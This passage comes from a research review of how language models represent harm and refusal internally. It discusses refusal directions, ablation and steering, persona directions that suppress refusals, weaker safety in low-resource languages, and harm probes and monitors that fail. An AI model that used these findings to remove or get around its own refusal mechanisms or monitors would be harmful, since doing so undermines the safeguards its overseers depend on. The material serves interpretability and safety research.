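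These hypotheses make different predictions. In the table, γ is the effect of a wording on all requests and τ is its extra effect on one request, as in the earlier formula.

| | Value plus noise | Cues alone | Weak link | Context-sensitive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording shift (γ) | small | large if the rewording removes a common cue | large if the wording weakens the link | none between equivalent wordings |
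| Pattern of DIF (τ) | little | in requests that contained the cue, harmful or not | mostly in harmful requests | only where purpose, audience or setting changed |
| Where flips occur | near the decision boundary | anywhere | anywhere, but more often where the harm signal is faint | wherever the context changed |
| Internal signs of harm when the model complies | faint | none once the cues are gone | clear | only as strong as the context warrants |
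| Training on more varied wordings | little effect | helps with similar wordings | helps with new wordings too | no effect on relevant differences |

A model's decision boundary consists of the requests it refuses about half the time. A small, incidental change in wording could lower a request's chance of refusal from 60% to 40%, a shift of only 0.8 in log-odds. Lowering it from 99.8% to below 50% takes a shift of more than 6, which is too large for an imprecise judgement of harm to explain.

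Some flips clearly occur near the boundary. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that for 14.3% of harmful prompts, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of 20 replies to the same wording. Many of these prompts would appear to flip under any rewording, so a study needs the repeat-draw baseline. But *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* found contradictions spread broadly across harmless requests in some cases and concentrated in particular areas of meaning in others, so one hypothesis probably won't fit every model.

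Behaviour alone can't easily show whether a model is responding to surface cues or detecting harm but linking it only weakly to refusal. Either could produce large shifts in refusal and flips on plainly harmful requests. The clearest difference is whether the model represents the request as harmful when it complies, and testing that requires examining the model's internals.

### How researchers find and test a direction

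Researchers can treat a model's activations, the list of numbers that represents the text at each layer, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction linked to refusal, they usually run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set at one layer, and subtract:

v = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / length of that difference

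Dividing by the length makes v one unit long. A new prompt with activations h gets the score h · v, which measures how far h lies in the direction of v.

Suppose there are two dimensions, with averages of (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt at (2, 1) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

A high score for harmful prompts shows only a correlation. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations as the model runs. They can remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, which moves the prompt in the example to (0.8, −0.6) and its score to zero. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v. Adding 3v moves the prompt to (3.8, 3.4) and raises its score to 5. A careful study repeats the change with a random direction of the same size, because any large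 disturbance can alter what a model writes.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. This suggested that refusal had a very simple mechanism, and most later work started from this finding.

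The two sets of prompts differ in how harmful they are, in whether the model is about to refuse, and often in style. A direction that separates them could represent any of these or a mixture, and the method can't show which.

### From one direction to several

Later studies compared the directions for different kinds of refusal using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size Gemma 2 9B uses, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

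*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* derived refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, unanswerable questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, though a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

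The team also broke the activations down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. A small core of features was active in every kind of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. Removing a direction based on a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated between 70% and 87% of the refusals of harmful prompts, depending on the model. Removing a direction based on a single set usually eliminated far fewer.

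The cosines are weaker evidence for a shared core than they look. Most of the directions come from subtracting the average for the same pool of harmless prompts from the average for each kind of refusal. If all these averages were scattered independently, and equally far from a common centre, the directions would still have cosines of about 0.5. The shared features and the effect of the mixed direction are better evidence.

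Steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, which the team compares to turning a single knob. But at the strengths the team reports in most detail, the models refused almost everything, harmful or not, so the effects could not differ much. Results at lower strengths followed the same broad pattern.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the shared baseline by giving each kind of refusal its own control prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and format the same within each set. One prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about a fictional person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide. The other two are controls, each changing one of these requests just enough to make it acceptable.

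The directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A classifier trained on safety refusals correctly recognised 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds differed markedly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

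Requests for unknowable facts are not harmful, so a direction they share with dangerous requests can't represent harm alone. It seems to represent the decision to decline, whatever the reason. However, the team kept only sets in which all six models refused both target prompts and answered both controls. This makes the comparison clean but excludes the inconsistent refusals we most want to explain.

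*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) separated the decision to refuse from how the model words its refusal. It compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal its own instructions. The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. Disabling the 250 internal features most closely tied to harmful requests lowered the refusal rate for those requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused 100% of requests to reveal its instructions. Disabling the features tied to questions about the model itself lowered the refusal rate for those questions to 35%, but the model still refused 95% of harmful requests.

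They then added a harm direction while the model answered questions about its own instructions. It still refused over 80% of the time, but words and phrases about danger and prohibition rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens (words or parts of words). With random directions, the rate was between 1.1 and 2.2. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the steered model said it could not provide information that might be used to harm others.

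The experiment used only ten such questions and one family of models, and the word list included stock phrases like "I cannot provide". Still, the result is a reason not to trust the explanations models give. If the stated reason can change while the decision stays the same, a refusal that mentions harm is weak evidence that the model refused because of harm.

### Harm without refusal

If harm recognition and refusal are separate inside a model, a request could trigger one without the other. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) looked for this separation by reading activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the full prompt, after the fixed markers that chat software adds. Prompts clustered by whether they were harmful at the first point and by whether the model would refuse at the second, where harmful requests that the model was about to answer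 clustered with harmless ones.

The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. Steering along either could make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish the two directions, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

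The first result is good evidence, because a direction that only made the model decline would be unlikely to make it say "Certainly". The second is less informative. The authors acknowledged, in reply to a reader's question, that the refusal direction may simply bring out words of refusal, such as "No". In that case, the model would answer "No" whether or not its judgement of the harm had changed.

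More recent studies also report signs of harm in cases where the model complied. In *SafeDepth*, a 2026 study of safety at different layers, 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous partway through the network but still led to a harmful answer. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined language models that write by gradually filling in a masked text. A classifier applied to their activations gave harmful compliance a median score of 0.998 and refusals of harmless requests a median of 0.008. A classifier that detected refusal would have scored the refusals higher. But a tenth of the refusals of harmless requests scored above 0.91, so the classifier seems to have detected refusal to some extent as well.

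### Low-resource languages

The fullest evidence for a weak link comes from languages that are rare online. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages, using 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each. They grouped the languages by their share of a large web archive. Ten languages, including English, Russian and Japanese, had more than 1% each. Six had less than 0.1% each: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

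The models refused these shares of the harmful prompts:

| Languages | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten high-resource | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| Six low-resource | 28.8% | 32.5% | 70.3% | 43.9% |

In the seven languages between these groups, the average was 78.9%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages on average, so their lower refusal rates there were not the result of confused, random refusals. A few combinations of model and language were much worse than average. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

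A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may not have detected the harm, or may have detected it and failed to refuse. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages. Removing this direction from prompts in those languages cut refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. They then used it to score prompts in the other languages.

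The scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, where guessing would give 0.5, and it was that high even in some languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. But harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages, and fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 4. Scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 for harmful prompts and 2 for harmless ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses 84% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. In another language, every score is one point lower. The model now refuses only 50% of the harmful prompts, but the AUC is 0.98 in both languages because the gap between the two curves is the same. In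 signal detection terms, discernment (d′) is unchanged and the model is less strict in the second language. The one-point shift is a γ in the earlier formula for wordings.

If the scores are too low, raising them should restore refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction did restore many, though low-resource languages needed more of it. Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier that added the direction when a prompt looked harmful and removed it when a prompt looked harmless. They set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts from the target language. Refusals rose to 67.2% for harmful prompts and 12.7% for harmless ones, widening the gap between the two rates from 34 to 54.5 points.

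The models still answered some harmful requests, for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had mislabelled 94% of these requests as harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them correctly and added the direction, but the model complied anyway. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two causes. In all three models, these requests lay closer to the classifier's threshold than the ones it had corrected, as expected if the harm signal is often faint.

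The paper's title is stronger than this evidence. A lower score means the model represents the request differently, so the failures aren't purely failures of action. The data do support the narrower claim in the text, that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. They are also evidence against the idea that the model is following a context-sensitive policy, since it is hard to think of a good reason to help with a crime because the request is in Khmer. The pattern may not hold for larger models. In Zhang and colleagues' study of closed models, more than a third of the configurations were least safe in English.

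### Whether the readable signal is harm

A classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts might be detecting something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers, called probes, on the activations of seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but far less accurate on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench, labelling nearly every harmful prompt as harmless.

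A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to any model's activations, was usually over 95% accurate on the original datasets, so the probes could also have succeeded without detecting harm. To check, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but keep its structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled most of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent prompts so that they no longer shared the harmful prompts' structure, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%.

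Part of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Aziz and colleagues comes from the measures. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a fixed threshold, so if all the scores in a new dataset are lower, accuracy on harmful prompts can fall to nearly zero even though harmful prompts still outscore harmless ones. The bread experiment is harder to explain away. Translation largely keeps the structure of a request, so a signal that survives translation could still partly reflect that structure. Aziz and colleagues did test their classifiers on two other safety datasets, where the classifiers worked well for Gemma, with balanced accuracy above 90%, and less well for Llama.

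Prompts that match in wording but differ in harm would make a better test. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses such pairs, for example a request for help embezzling an employer's money and a request for help handling it honestly. XSTest's edited questions could serve the same purpose.

If models often recognised harm that they failed to act on, a monitor that reads their internal signals should catch harmful requests that they let through. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared 38 monitors, including a few ordinary text classifiers, with the models' own refusals on reworded requests. Every monitor that beat the refusals was coupled to the model's decision, so it wasn't an independent measure of harm. Each model also answered hundreds of harmful requests that three harm detectors, two of them internal, all missed.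 The model may not have recognised the harm in those requests.

By the definition used here, a model that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones has a learned value only if that information leads it to refuse, and does so across wordings. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a model that does not meet this definition, Codestral-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code that had little safety training. A probe at the model's best layer separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, yet the model rarely refused anything, and amplifying its refusal direction never produced a refusal. A model needs to represent crime and violence to predict text about them, whether or not it refuses harmful requests.

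### Persona

The strength of the link may also depend on the character a model is playing. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under contrasting instructions about how to behave. They added it to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and sent each model 313 harmful prompts.

Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. In Llama, 56% of the replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate and 42% bypassed the refusal, so the drop in refusals did not make every reply harmful. The persona direction was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it was not simply cancelling the refusal direction.

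Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes a refusal signal but the persona stops it from being expressed. Adding the refusal direction at later layers partly restored refusals, while adding it at an early layer did not. Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But they removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which simply undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and Llama then refused 85.9% of the time. This shows that much of the added direction's effect on refusal came after that point, which is consistent with the persona blocking the refusal signal in later layers but doesn't prove it.

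If the account is right, some changes of wording or setting could affect refusals by changing the model's persona rather than its judgement of harm. The model might then have a stable if-then profile, strict in one role and lax in another, without following any sensible policy. *The Unsampled Truth* raised a similar concern about surveys of models.

### Training on more varied wordings

Training experiments can also separate the hypotheses. If a model already detects harm and only the link to refusal is weak, a modest amount of varied training should improve refusals on wordings that were not in the training data. If the model relies on cues, training should mainly improve refusals on wordings similar to the new examples.

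*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals can shift with the grammatical form of a request while its harm stays readable inside the model, and that more varied training data narrows the gap. *HARC* (2026) strengthened the link between harmfulness and refusal directly, by training models so that their internal directions for the two worked together. Its method gave a better overall balance of resistance to attack, general ability and usability than six other safety methods, and did not increase over-refusal. This fits the weak-link hypothesis. But *HARC* also found that some successful attacks on the original models had suppressed the harmfulness signal itself, so a stronger link can't fix every failure.

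The most informative version of this experiment would vary harm and wording separately. Researchers could write each request in a harmful and a harmless form, put both forms into ten wordings, train a model on five of the wordings, and test it on the other five. If the model refused more of the harmful requests and still refused few of the harmless ones, it would have learned something close to a value. If it refused more of both, it would have learned to refuse more in general. If it refused no more of either, it would have learned only the five wordings it was trained on.

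### One model and many models

A factor found across models need not correspond to a direction inside any one of them, or vice versa. A direction describes only which activations in a single model lead it to refuse, so a cosine of 0.5 between two directions is not evidence that the corresponding refusal rates correlate at 0.5 across models.

Suppose that all of a model's refusals use a single refusal direction, and that this is true of every model. One developer trains its models so that requests about weapons activate that direction strongly and requests about drugs activate it weakly, and another developer does the opposite. Across their models, strictness about weapons and strictness about drugs will be negatively correlated, and a factor analysis will not find one general trait of strictness. A factor analysis can just as well find one general trait where the underlying tendencies are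 separate, as in the earlier example of cautious developers who train several such tendencies into the same models.

The causal reading of a trait requires something inside a model that can change many of its refusals together, and the internal results offer a plausible candidate in a shared direction. Such a direction also fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts shift strictness more easily than discernment, since steering along a refusal direction raises refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. But the differences between two developers' models may arise earlier in the model's computation, in which requests each model classifies as harmful, and studies of the refusal direction alone would miss them.

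Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Arditi et al. and Wang et al. tested models with up to 72 billion, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes no claim about models with 70 billion or more, where additional circuitry might separate the directions it studied. The leading closed models also have far more safety training and often reason at length before they answer. Outside researchers can't read or change these models' activations, so for now mainly their developers can test whether harm recognition and refusal are separable in them.
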